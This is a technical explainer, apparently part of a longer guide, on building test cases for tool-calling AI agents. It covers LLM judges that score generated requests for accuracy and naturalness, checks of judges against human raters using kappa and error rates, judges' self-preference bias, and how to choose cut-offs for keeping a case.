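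The simulated user can also make mistakes, which may cause the agent to fail. *MultiVerse* cites τ²-bench, where 40–47% of conversations with a simulator taken from an earlier benchmark contained errors. The figure was still 16% in a new set of tasks that restricted what the simulated user could do. If the tester only wants to know whether the agent asks for a missing value, it is safer to end the test at the agent's question and check that it concerns that value.

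For request C, it is probably best to supply the date and accept priority 3 or 4. A help-desk worker would most likely choose a priority and open the ticket, so failing an agent for doing the same would be harsh. A clarifying question makes more sense when a required value is missing or a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

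## Scoring requests for accuracy and naturalness

The LLM judge gives each generated request two scores from 1 to 5, one for accuracy and one for naturalness. The accuracy score falls when a value from the reference call is missing or wrong, and the naturalness score falls when the request merely lists its information. Bandlamudi and colleagues use both scores in IBM's framework, where naturalness is called fluency. The documentation for IBM's AgentToolkit software defines the scores in nearly the same way.

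### What the judge reads

IBM's prompt gives the judge (Llama-3.1-405B) the tool specification, the reference call and the request. It defines fluency, then accuracy, and follows each definition with sample requests and the scores they should get. The judge returns both ratings together. The prompt doesn't describe the levels between 1 and 5 in words, so the examples have to show what separates a 3 from a 4.

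The judge needs the specification as well as the call. Without the priority scale, it could reasonably mark the value 3 as missing from a request that says "high priority".

The general definition of accuracy covers only missing and incorrect parameters, but the prompt also lowers the score for additional values. This penalty is worth keeping. If a request also asked the help desk to copy in Ana's manager, it would still contain all the values in the reference call, but create_ticket has no field for a manager, so an agent might sensibly ask a question or look for another tool.

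### Three requests and their scores

Requests A, B and C all belong to the VPN call with priority 3 and the due date 2026-12-11. Under IBM's rubric, reasonable scores would be:

| Request | Accuracy | Naturalness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Create a ticket with subject VPN down, email ana@example.org, priority 3 and due_by 2026-12-11." | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B: "Hi, could you log a ticket for ana@example.org? Call it 'VPN down' and make it high priority, please. She needs it fixed by December 11, 2026." | 5 | 5 | 5 |
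| C: "Can you log a ticket called 'VPN down' for ana@example.org? It's fairly urgent, she'd like it fixed by Friday." | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Requests A and B both convey every value, but A sounds less natural because few employees would write "due_by". Request C sounds as natural as B but is less accurate because "fairly urgent" and "by Friday" are vague.

The last column shows why a tester should keep the two scores separate. C has a higher average than A because its natural wording offsets its unclear values. But A is still a usable test, though an easy one, while an agent can fail C without doing anything wrong.

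The 3 for request C is debatable because IBM's rubric has no rule for relative dates. One judge might accept "by Friday" because the date in the reference call is a Friday, while another might count the date as missing. IBM's prompt doesn't include the current date, so the judge can't tell which date "Friday" means. *LoopTool* (2025), a system that corrects training data for tool calls, includes the time of the conversation in its judge's prompt. A tester can do the same and add a rule that a relative date is accurate only if it resolves to the date in the reference call, based on the current date given to the agent.

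With today's date set to Monday, December 7, 2026, "by Friday" becomes accurate and request C's score rises to about 4. If the test case also accepts priority 3 or 4, request C deserves a 5. The judge should therefore have everything that will apply when the test runs, including the date and the accepted values, so that it rates the same test the agent will take.

The naturalness rubric counts listing as a sign of robotic writing, but plenty of people write requests as lists, like the hurried manager's message that began "Ticket pls". A judge that follows the rubric strictly would give that message a low score, and a filter would then remove some of the most realistic requests. Adding a graded example in which such a message scores high should help.

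### Faults that the two scores miss

Before IBM's framework, *Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen et al., 2024) checked training data for tool-using models against six yes/no criteria. Three apply to the request: it contains the necessary details (specificity), its parts belong together (coherence), and the available tools can fulfil it (solvability). The other three apply to the tool calls: their parameter values match the request (parameter alignment), they do everything the user asked (sufficiency), and none is superfluous (minimality). IBM's accuracy score roughly covers specificity and parameter alignment.

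Automatic checks using GPT-3.5 found at least one fault in 84.0% of the examples in ToolBench, a large collection built on real web services, and in 44.8% of those in the smaller ToolAlpaca. These percentages are rough because the checks made mistakes, but unfiltered collections of that period clearly contained many bad examples.

Iskander and colleagues considered a fluency criterion but dropped it because nearly every text was fluent. Their criterion covered grammar, spelling and style, and request A would meet it. IBM uses "fluency" to mean whether a person would phrase the request that way, and models' requests still vary widely in this respect.

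A request can get 5 for both accuracy and naturalness and still make a bad test. The ratings for the Toucan tasks cover several such cases. Xu and colleagues had a model rate each task from 1 to 5 on six qualities:

- Tool selection difficulty: how hard it is to work out which tools the task needs. A request that names create_ticket outright would get the lowest rating.
- Tool selection uniqueness: whether other tools could do the job equally well. If the help desk also had a tool called report_incident, request B might fit both, and an agent that chose the other one would fail unfairly.
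- Question quality: how clear, specific and well put the request is.
- Scenario realism: how believable the situation is. IBM's request to set a location ID to "Paris" should do badly here, however well a model phrases it.
- Verifiability: how easily someone can check the final answer. A ticket number is easy to check, while advice on how to word a complaint is not.
- Stability: whether the answer stays the same at other times, in other places and on other systems. Request C should lose points for "by Friday".

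The Toucan judge receives the descriptions of all available tools, which it needs for the first two ratings. IBM's prompt contains only one specification, so its judge can't detect when another tool would also fit.

These ratings can't replace the accuracy score, because Toucan's tasks have no reference values to compare with the request. Another drawback for tests is that the top level of the quality rating requires a request to be "professionally written", which favours polished messages over the manager's hurried one. In a sample record, Xu and colleagues average the six ratings into an overall score, so a task with 1 for verifiability and 5 for everything else would average 4.3.

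Tasks with several calls need further checks, because every call can be correct while the order is wrong. Karumuri and colleagues have their judge rate four things in Agent Seer's scenarios: whether the task needs a tool at all, whether the calls use the right tools, whether they come in the right order, and whether their arguments are right. The argument score is the average of six aspects, each rated from 0 to 10 and then converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

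- completeness: all required parameters are present;
- names: they match the schema exactly;
- values: they are correct and come from the request or an earlier result;
- types: for example, a number where the schema requires one;
- formats: for example, dates in the required form;
- relevance: there are no parameters that the schema lacks.

The prompt also instructs the judge to let serious errors lower other ratings. A wrong parameter name or a missing required parameter lowers the ratings for value, type and format to near zero. A wrong value does the same to the ratings for type, format and relevance. Otherwise, a call with the wrong priority would still earn most of the points because it has an integer in a field with the right name.

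Suppose a user says "urgent", but the expected call has priority 3, and the judge gives 0 for values and full marks for everything else. Without the penalty, the argument score would be 0.83. With it, four of the six aspects score about zero, and the argument score drops to 0.33. The overall score drops much less, to 0.78. It is the average of 1, 1 and 0.33, because the tool was necessary and well chosen, and order doesn't apply to a single call.

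Karumuri and colleagues also tried using the lowest of the four scores instead of their average. The overall mean fell from 0.911 to 0.781, but the ranking of the seven tool collections hardly changed, so the average seems adequate for comparing collections. The lowest score is more useful for deciding whether to keep a single test case, because one wrong value is enough to spoil the test.

Scoring each aspect separately also shows the tester what to repair, which a single accuracy score doesn't. In Agent Seer's scenarios, values were the weakest aspect of the arguments in 223 records, and completeness was the weakest in only 16. This suggests working on how the generator picks values.

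For single-call tests, realism is probably the most useful rating to add to IBM's two, followed by uniqueness when several tools do similar things. The ratings for order matter only when a task needs more than one call.

### Checks that need no judge

Ordinary software can do part of this work. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARC, an IBM component that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. Fixed rules catch nonexistent tools, unknown or missing arguments, wrong types and other schema violations. LLM judges check for unsuitable tools and for values with no basis in the conversation. A separate step handles mismatched formats and units, such as those for dates and currencies.

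The same division of labour suits test cases. *GenesisFunc* (2026), which generates training data, pairs a rule checker with a model that checks for errors of meaning. *SynAE* (2026), a framework for measuring the quality of synthetic test data, uses an LLM judge by default but lets users supply rules instead. Running the rules first makes sense because they need almost no compute and always give the same result.

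Schema validation compares the reference call with the tool specification. It doesn't look at the request, so it can't distinguish A, B and C.

Literal matching searches the request for each value in the reference call. It finds all four values in request A, but only the subject and the email address in B and C. If the program also converts dates and looks up the words for each priority in the specification, it finds all four values in request B. In request C, it finds the word "urgent", which stands for priority 4, not 3, so it correctly flags the request.

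Short numbers can cause false matches. For example, a search for priority 3 will match a ticket about a printer on floor 3, whatever the ticket's priority. Literal matching is most reliable for names, addresses and long identifiers, where a judge may well overlook a single wrong character. The program can also flag any address or number in the request that is not in the call.

A round trip tests whether the request contains enough information to reproduce the call. A second model reads only the request, the tool specifications and the context the agent will have, and writes a call. A program then compares this call with the reference call. Unlike IBM's judge, the second model never sees the reference call, so the expected values can't influence how it reads the request.

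| Check | Request A | Request B | Request C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validation of the reference call | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Literal matching | Finds all four values | Finds subject and email | Finds subject and email |
| Matching with dates and priority words converted | Finds all four values | Finds all four values | Finds "urgent" (4) instead of 3 |
| Round trip without today's date | Same call | Same call | Model has to guess the date |
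| Round trip with today's date | Same call | Same call | Right date, priority 3 or 4 |

A capable second model should produce these results. Repeating the round trip a few times helps with request C. If the model sometimes writes 3 and sometimes 4, the request is probably ambiguous, but repetition won't reveal the fault if the model happens to write 3 every time.

In *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026), Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues at IBM use a round trip to filter training conversations. They keep an example if the new calls contain every argument value from the original calls, even if they also contain extra values. This works because the new calls then replace the original ones. *ToolLoop* (2026) also has a model write the fully specified calls from the finished request.

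A tester who keeps the original reference call should require the new call to match it in both directions, apart from differences that the test case explicitly allows. Suppose the reference call for a printer ticket has no due date, but the request asks for a repair by Friday. The new call would contain all the original values plus a date, so it would pass a check for the original values alone. An agent that correctly included the date would then fail the test.

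It is uncertain how well round trips work for tool calls. *claimcheck* (2026), which deals with formal specifications of software, cites a comparison on mathematical statements in the proof language Lean. A round trip scored 0.65 on F1, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, while another check using the same model scored 0.85. In that field, a model often has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. The gap may be smaller for tool calls because a program can compare them value by value.

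Iskander and colleagues tried something close to half a round trip, with encouraging results. In a sample of 50 ToolBench examples, GPT-3.5 caught 36% of the faulty requests when asked directly whether each request was specific enough, and 84% when it had to extract each required value from the request or mark it as missing. To check parameter alignment, they also compared the extracted values with those in the call. This raised the share of faults found from 71% to 92%, although a slightly larger share of the flags were false. The model is old and the sample small, but making a model look for each value before judging the request is an easy precaution.

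The extraction prompts also show a limit of this method. In one example, "17 March" counts as a match for "17-3", so the date in request B would pass. But in another, "tomorrow" is extracted without being converted to a date, so "by Friday" would still need a conversion rule.

A round trip can also reject a good request because the second model misinterpreted it, so it is risky to use as the only filter. A mismatch is best treated as a reason to check the case again.

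### Writing the judge's prompt

IBM's five levels are a reasonable choice. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Overall, people and models agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. However, the best scale varied by task, and none of the tasks involved tool requests. The raters could also use fractions, so the result concerns the range of numbers more than the number of levels.

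Describing each level of the rating scale probably matters more than choosing the perfect range. Toucan's prompt describes every rating. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), more detailed instructions made scores steadier when the prompt was reworded, but they hardly improved the judges' ability to tell better texts from worse ones. Detailed level descriptions should therefore help mainly with consistency.

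Toucan's prompt also requires detailed reasoning before each score. *APIGen* (2024), an earlier generator of training data, requires reasoning too, along with a yes/no verdict. IBM's prompt requires only the ratings. A language model writes its answer from start to finish, so its reasoning can affect the score only if it comes first. The tester can also read the reasoning to see which value the judge considered missing.

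Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Karumuri and colleagues set their judge's temperature to 0 so that the same text would get the same score each time. Repeatable scores are convenient when a threshold decides which cases to keep, but a judge that misinterprets "fairly urgent" will probably do so on every run. Some current models don't allow a temperature of 0. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had to run GPT-5.6 Luna at 1.0. With such a model, the tester can score each request three times and take the middle score.

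IBM's judge rates fluency and accuracy in the same output, so one score could influence the other, which psychologists call a halo effect. Request C, for example, might get a higher accuracy score because it sounds natural. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a test of judges that handle images as well as text, found that judges were more likely to favour the same answer on every criterion when they assessed all the criteria at once, even though they were instructed to treat each one separately.

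The effect may not be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), it varied widely among twelve models that graded essays, but none showed more of it than the more susceptible of the two human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch studied whether cheaper models could replace three LLM judges. They ran the judges on 5,003 pairs of texts and criteria, both one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric in one prompt. Their main conclusions were the same either way, and higher reasoning effort didn't change them.

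With only two criteria, separate prompts cost little, so it seems sensible to use them. They also let the tester give each judge just the information it needs. An accuracy prompt for create_ticket could look like this:

```
Today is Monday, December 7, 2026. The agent knows this date.

Tool specification: {specification}
Reference call, with all accepted values: {reference call}
Request: {request}

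For each argument in the reference call, the grader quotes the words in the request that convey it, or writes "missing" if there are none. The grader accepts the same value in a different format. It accepts a relative date only if, counted from today's date, it gives the date in the reference call.

Then list anything the request asks for that is not in the call.

Finally, rate the accuracy of the request:
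5  Every value is clear, and the request asks for nothing else.
4  One value has a second possible reading.
3  Several values do, or one value is missing, wrong or extra.
2  Several values are missing, wrong or extra.
1  The request describes a different task.
```

The naturalness prompt can leave out the reference call, since the judge only has to decide whether a person would write the message. It needs a description of the likely users and example requests with scores. For the help desk, the examples could include request A, scored 1, and request B and the manager's hurried message, both scored 5.

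## Checking the judge's scores against people and other judges

An LLM judge can accept a faulty test case, for example by overlooking a missing due date, or reject a good one by misreading the request. To find out how often this happens, testers compare the judge's scores with those from people or another judge.

Bandlamudi and colleagues compared their judge with people on "15% of the test set" and found 89% agreement on accuracy and 93% on fluency. It isn't clear how many requests this involved. The "test set" seems more likely to be the 747 generated test cases than the 78 examples they set aside when fine-tuning Granite. Fifteen percent of 747 is about 112, and agreement on 100 and 104 of those gives 89% and 93%. Fifteen percent of 78 is about 12, and neither published figure is possible with 12 requests, since one disagreement gives 92% agreement and two give 83%.

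With 112 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 94% for accuracy and from 87% to 96% for fluency. The difference between accuracy and fluency could well be due to chance.

A bigger problem is that the researchers don't define agreement. On a scale from 1 to 5, it could mean the same score, a score within one point, or the same verdict on whether the request is good enough. They also don't report how many people rated each request, or whether the raters saw the judge's scores first.

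### When most requests are good

Raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is when most requests are good. IBM's judge gave high accuracy scores to 629 of the 747 requests (84%). If people also considered 84% of them accurate, a program that approved every request would agree with people 84% of the time.

Suppose a person and a judge each decide whether 100 requests for create_ticket are good enough to use:

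| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person considers it good | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| Person considers it bad | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

They agree on 89 of the 100 requests, which matches IBM's figure for accuracy. But the judge accepts seven of the ten bad requests, and accepting every request would have given 90% agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement p<sub>e</sub> that would arise if the person and the judge decided independently but accepted as many requests as they do now:

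κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>e</sub> is 0.90 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.844, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844), or about 0.29. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a judge that accepts everything gets 0.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with tools and images, had a similar result. One of its LLM judges checks, among other things, whether the simulated users convey all the important details and sound human, which is close to IBM's accuracy and naturalness criteria. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 77 of 100 conversations, but kappa was only 0.14. The annotator failed ten of the simulated users, and the judge passed six of those. Ten cases from one annotator are too few to estimate the judge's error rate precisely, but they show that 77% agreement is not good evidence that the judge is reliable.

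A second judge in the same benchmark decides whether the agent completed its task. It agreed with the majority of three experts 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The experts passed only 44% of the agents, so the judge couldn't have reached that level of agreement by approving everything.

### Lenient and strict judges

Kappa still combines two kinds of mistake that affect a test differently. A false accept adds a case that an agent can fail without doing anything wrong. Losing a good case to a false reject matters less, unless the judge keeps rejecting the same kind of request, such as hurried messages from managers.

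The researchers behind *MM-ToolSandBox* tried four models as judges of the agents and compared each with the experts:

| Judge | Agreement | Failed agents it passed | Successful agents it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 4% | 27% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 18% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 4% | 41% |

Claude and Qwen agree with people almost equally well but make opposite mistakes. The researchers chose Claude because it rarely passes a failure.

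Other studies have mostly found judges too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges assessed feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. They recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested whether judges detect answers that conflict with human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, but ChatGPT did not. Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm without graded examples in its prompt, and about five with them.

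None of these studies used requests for tool calls, and the direction of the error depends on the model, the task and the prompt. A tester therefore can't assume that a new judge is lenient or strict.

### Correlations and second judges

When researchers keep the scores instead of converting them to accept-or-reject decisions, they often report a correlation. Xu and colleagues had people rate 50 random Toucan tasks and calculated the Pearson correlation between the human ratings and those of several models. GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2 correlated best with the human ratings overall, and Xu and colleagues chose Kimi-K2 because it was cheaper to run.

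This is a reasonable way to choose a judge, but 50 tasks leave a lot of uncertainty. A correlation of 0.7 on 50 items, for example, has a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.82, so a small lead for one model may be luck. Pearson correlation also ignores any constant difference between the judge's scores and people's. If a judge rates every request one point higher than people do, the correlation is still 1, but a filter that keeps scores of 4 and above will accept everything that people rated 3.

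Karumuri and colleagues had no human ratings for Agent Seer, so they compared their Gemini judge with one from another company, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Both rated the generated tool calls and the coherence of the conversations, which covers qualities such as logical flow and staying on topic. The results, on scales from 0 to 1, were very different:

| | Tool calling | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Records that both judges scored | 384 | 380 |
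| Correlation between the judges (r) | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Average difference, Qwen minus Gemini | about 0 | about −0.16 |
| Correlation between their rankings of the seven tool collections | 0.86 | 0.46 |

The judges weren't interchangeable. Gemini gave its lowest average coherence score to Git, while Qwen gave its lowest to Illustrator. They also differed on tool calling, where Illustrator averaged 0.898 with Gemini and 0.821 with Qwen.

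The gap probably exists because a judge can check a tool call against a specification, while coherence is more a matter of impression. When doctoral students checked ToolFlow's conversations, their scores also matched GPT-4's more closely for accuracy than for naturalness. *SimXAI* (2026), which deals with conversational systems that explain AI predictions, found that judges and people agreed about 90% of the time on whether an answer was faithful to a tool's output. They also agreed about 90% of the time on whether a question depended on the earlier conversation in one application, but only 76.6% of the time in another.

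IBM's results don't fit this pattern, since agreement was slightly higher for fluency than for accuracy. Apart from chance, one explanation is that IBM's idea of fluency is unusually easy to check. A judge can tell quite reliably whether a request just lists its parameters, which is easier than judging whether an employee would really write it.

Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *SynthTools*, tested a judge on a task that is easier to check. Their system uses a language model to imitate tools. The judge reads the tool specification, the call and the imitated response, then decides whether the response is correct. In one example, the imitated tool accepted a call with a start date later than its end date, and the judge correctly classified the response as incorrect.

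The judge was right in 680 of 698 cases (97%). The most convincing evidence is from 200 stress tests, many with deliberately wrong responses, on which it made three errors. In the other 498 cases, the imitated tool was right 98% of the time, so a judge that accepted everything would have done as well. Castellani and colleagues also report no false positives, which presumably means the judge never accepted a wrong response. But they had refined its prompt on handmade examples of subtle errors, so it may do worse on kinds of error they didn't anticipate.

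A second judge is much cheaper than a group of human raters, but agreement between two judges doesn't prove either is right. Both may accept "by Friday" for the same bad reason, because both can see the date in the reference call. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

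*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) generates training data for agents and filters it with GLM-5.2, which agreed with GPT-6 Sol on 91 of 100 random examples. The researchers took the sample before filtering, so it included cases that the filter would reject. As they conclude, the result suggests that GPT-6 Sol would have kept mostly the same data. They also treat it as support for using an LLM filter at all, but they would need to compare the filter's verdicts with people's to show that. A second LLM judge is more useful for finding disagreements, which a person can then settle.

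### Judges that favour familiar text

Comparing two judges from different families can also show whether one of them favours text it wrote itself (self-preference) or text from related models (family preference). This matters for generated tests because the same model often writes and judges them. Kimi-K2, which rated Toucan's tasks, was one of the five models that wrote them. Agent Seer's scenarios came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the judge was the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash according to the paper's main text but Flash-Lite according to an appendix. IBM used Mixtral and Granite to write the requests and Llama, from a different family, to judge them.

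Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that rates its own text highly may have written better text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments that stand in for the answers' true quality.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compares how different judges treated the same answers. Models from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) made 9,312 choices between pairs of answers. Each family's answers got more support from that family's judge than from the other three, by 3.4 percentage points for Llama, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. This advantage remained when the researchers took human preferences into account. Before the researchers compared each judge with the other three, the Qwen judge seemed strongly biased towards Qwen's answers and the Yi judge almost unbiased, because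 Qwen's answers were the strongest overall and Yi's the weakest.

Familiarity may explain part of this. Tokens (words or parts of words) were, on average, about twice as predictable to the judges in text from their own family. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish the cause.

Not every model has this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own text, some weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B rated its own text lower. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. When the researchers labelled the selections, judges gave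 higher scores to those marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another's, even when the labels were false.

This suggests that a filter's naturalness scores are more at risk than its accuracy scores, because naturalness depends on style. A judge might find polished requests from its own model family natural because they resemble what it would write. The bias can also affect judgments of tool use. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the Qwen judge gave Qwen agents success rates 6.8 points higher than the Gemini judge did, while the gap for other agents was 1.3 points. The Claude judge had no clear preference for Claude agents.

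Most of these studies used models that are old by late 2026, so the exact effect sizes may not hold for newer models. It still makes sense to choose a judge from a different family than the model that writes the requests, and to leave that model's name out of the judge's prompt.

### A procedure for checking a judge

A tester needs to examine both accepted and rejected requests, because reading only the accepted ones can reveal bad cases in the test but not good cases that the filter rejected.

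Suppose a generator writes 1,000 requests for the help desk's tools, and the judge accepts 800 and rejects 200. The tester draws 100 at random from each group. People find that 5 of the accepted requests are bad and 30 of the rejected ones are good. Scaling these results up to the full groups gives:

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Judge rejects | 60 | 140 | 200 |
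| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The judge accepts 40 of 180 bad requests, a false-accept rate of 22%, and rejects 60 of 820 good ones, a false-reject rate of 7%. Bad cases make up 40 of the 800 in the finished test, or 5%. A report should state which rate it gives, because "5% false accepts" sounds much better than 22%. These figures are also imprecise, since finding 5 bad requests in a sample of 100 is consistent with a true share of about 2% to 11%, or roughly 20 to 90 bad cases in the 800-case test.

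Two people should label each request independently. They shouldn't know the judge's scores, which model wrote the request or whether the filter kept it, so the tester should mix the kept and rejected requests. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the three experts who assessed the agents had the same instructions and information as the judge but didn't see its verdicts. They agreed with each other 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for the judge. Awuni and colleagues got a kappa of only 0.48 between their two human raters, which is too low for any judge to agree closely with both.

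Giving people the same information as the judge works well for naturalness. For accuracy, it is probably better to have them fill in the arguments by hand, using only what the agent will see. If they fill in different values, the request may well be ambiguous. A third person can settle other disagreements.

When bad requests are rare, a random sample may contain too few to test the judge. The tester can create more, for example by deleting the deadline from a good request or changing the priority in its reference call. *SynAE* did something similar by replacing arguments in correct calls with ones that didn't satisfy the user's instruction. As the share of spoiled examples rose, the share its judge rated valid fell by nearly the same amount. Planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones, so the tester should report them separately. A judge that catches all 50 planted faults could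 still miss about 6% of such faults.

Running the same request through the judge several times also shows how consistent its judgments are. *EvoSpatial* (2026), which uses a judge to manage an agent's library of skills and tools, reports this consistency (91.3%) separately from the judge's agreement with people (85.3%) and the rate at which it accepts unsupported items (8.0%).

The two error rates help the tester choose a threshold, and they also allow a better estimate of how good the generated requests are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains why the judge's raw acceptance rate is misleading: it includes some bad cases and leaves out some good ones. The correction is:

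share of good cases = (acceptance rate − false-accept rate) / (1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate)

If the judge accepts 60% of a new batch, the help desk's error rates imply that about 54% of the requests are good, from (0.60 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22 − 0.07). *Beyond Consensus* uses a more elaborate statistical model for the same purpose. It estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2% using a small set of human labels.

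This correction only works if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new batch. Those rates may change with a different generator. For example, a judge that reliably finds missing values in Mixtral's lists may overlook them in Granite's smoother sentences. The tester should therefore label a fresh sample whenever the generator or its prompt changes. If only the judge or its prompt changes, the tester can run the new judge on the old sample, because the human labels describe the requests and remain valid. Companies sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name, so rerunning the judge on that sample occasionally is worthwhile even when nothing seems to have changed.

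## Choosing the thresholds for keeping a case

A low threshold lets faulty cases into the test, while a high one discards many good cases, often more of some kinds than others. The best threshold depends on the judge's error rates and the quality of the generated requests.

### Published cut-offs

Bandlamudi and colleagues at IBM filtered their cases by accuracy alone. Before comparing two models as agents, they kept only cases with "high accuracy", but they don't report which scores counted as high. For a separate analysis of naturalness, they used cases with an accuracy score of 4 or more.

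Other researchers kept a case only if it met several conditions. For MCP-Bench, Wang and colleagues required scores of at least 9 out of 10 for solvability and 5 out of 10 for practical utility, and people then inspected the tasks. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that build their own tools, required a score above 3 out of 5 on every dimension and a judgment that the task was solvable.

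Two pipelines for training data use similar rules. *UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum for each score and for their average. *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which writes tasks to fit tool calls that have already run, requires a realism score and four pass/fail verdicts, including one on whether the task has exactly one correct answer.

| Source | What a case needed | Cases kept |
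|---|---|---|
| Bandlamudi and colleagues, comparison of agents | High accuracy (no number given) | 629 of 747 |
| Bandlamudi and colleagues, analysis of naturalness | Accuracy of at least 4 out of 5 | No figure given |
| Wang and colleagues (MCP-Bench) | Solvability of at least 9 and utility of at least 5 out of 10, then human inspection | 104 tasks |
| Xia and colleagues | More than 3 out of 5 for quality, realism, verifiability and stability; solvable; then manual review | 2,150 tasks |
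| Liang and colleagues | At least 4 out of 10 on each of six scores, with an average of at least 8 | 2,937 examples |
| Lu and colleagues | Realism of at least 5 out of 10, plus four pass/fail verdicts | About half |

Most of these papers state their thresholds without justifying them. Lu and colleagues come closest, because people checked a sample of their filter's decisions. But checking how well one setting works doesn't show whether another would work better.

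Interpreting a cut-off also requires the rubric. In MCP-Bench's rubric, a utility score of 4 or 5 means "mostly academic exercise", so the cut-off of 5 admits tasks that few people would need done. The solvability cut-off falls between 8 and 9, which share one description that allows minor ambiguities, so the rubric doesn't help the judge choose between them. A cut-off works better between two scores that the rubric describes differently.

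### Why accuracy gets the stricter cut-off

An inaccurate case can fail an agent that acted correctly, while an unnatural one mainly makes the test easier. In IBM's analysis of naturalness, the share of error-free cases fell from 92% at a fluency score of 2 to 65% at a score of 5.

Some of that drop may come from faulty cases. The analysis included requests with an accuracy score of 4, and a natural phrase such as "fairly urgent" is more likely to leave a value unclear than a list is. Still, a test full of robotic requests would probably make an agent look better than it is.

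UniToolCall keeps a case if its six scores add up to at least 48, so a case with a 4 on one score can stay if the other five average at least 8.8. The low score can be for naturalness or for "tool-fit", which covers whether the request provides the necessary parameters. A request with a missing value could therefore be kept because the rest of the example is good. For a test, accuracy should have its own cut-off.

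For the help desk, a sensible rule would be to keep cases that score 5 for accuracy and at least 3 for naturalness. In a case that scores 4 for accuracy, one value can be read in two ways, so the tester should drop the case or accept both readings. Request B passes, and so does request C once the agent knows the date and the test accepts both priorities. Request A fails on naturalness, but a tester who is short of cases could keep it and report the results for such requests separately.

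### What a stricter cut-off costs

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 requests, of which people would consider 800 good and 200 bad. The judge gives them these accuracy scores:

| Accuracy score | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 640 | 20 |
| 4 | 120 | 40 |
| 3 or lower | 40 | 140 |

With a cut-off of 4, the filter keeps 95% of the good cases and 30% of the bad ones. That leaves 820 cases, of which 60 (7.3%) are bad. If all 60 are impossible to pass, a perfect agent would score only 93%.

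With a cut-off of 5, only 20 bad cases remain, but the filter also discards another 120 good ones. The tester loses three good cases for each bad case removed. An alternative is to have a person read the 160 cases that scored exactly 4, which might take a few hours:

| Rule | Good cases kept | Bad cases kept | Total | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 4 and 5 | 760 | 60 | 820 | 7.3% |
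| Keep only 5 | 640 | 20 | 660 | 3.0% |
| Keep 5, and let a person decide on each 4 | 760 | 20 | 780 | 2.6% |

The last row assumes that the person makes no mistakes. Even so, reading the borderline cases is probably the best use of limited human time, since a quarter of them are bad, compared with 3% of those that scored 5.

The quality of the generator matters as much as the cut-off. If g is the share of generated cases that are good, k the share of good cases that the filter keeps and f the share of bad cases that it keeps, then:

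share of kept cases that are bad = (1 − g)f / (gk + (1 − g)f)

In the example, g is 0.8, k is 0.95 and f is 0.3. If only half of the generated cases were good, 24% of the cases kept with the same judge and cut-off would be bad. Improving the prompt used to write the requests could then help more than raising the cut-off.

Firefly comes close to this second situation. Lu and colleagues had people judge 50 tasks the filter had kept and 50 it had rejected, without knowing which were which. A task counted as good if it was clear, had only one defensible answer and had a correct recorded answer. 78% of the kept tasks and 38% of the rejected ones were good.

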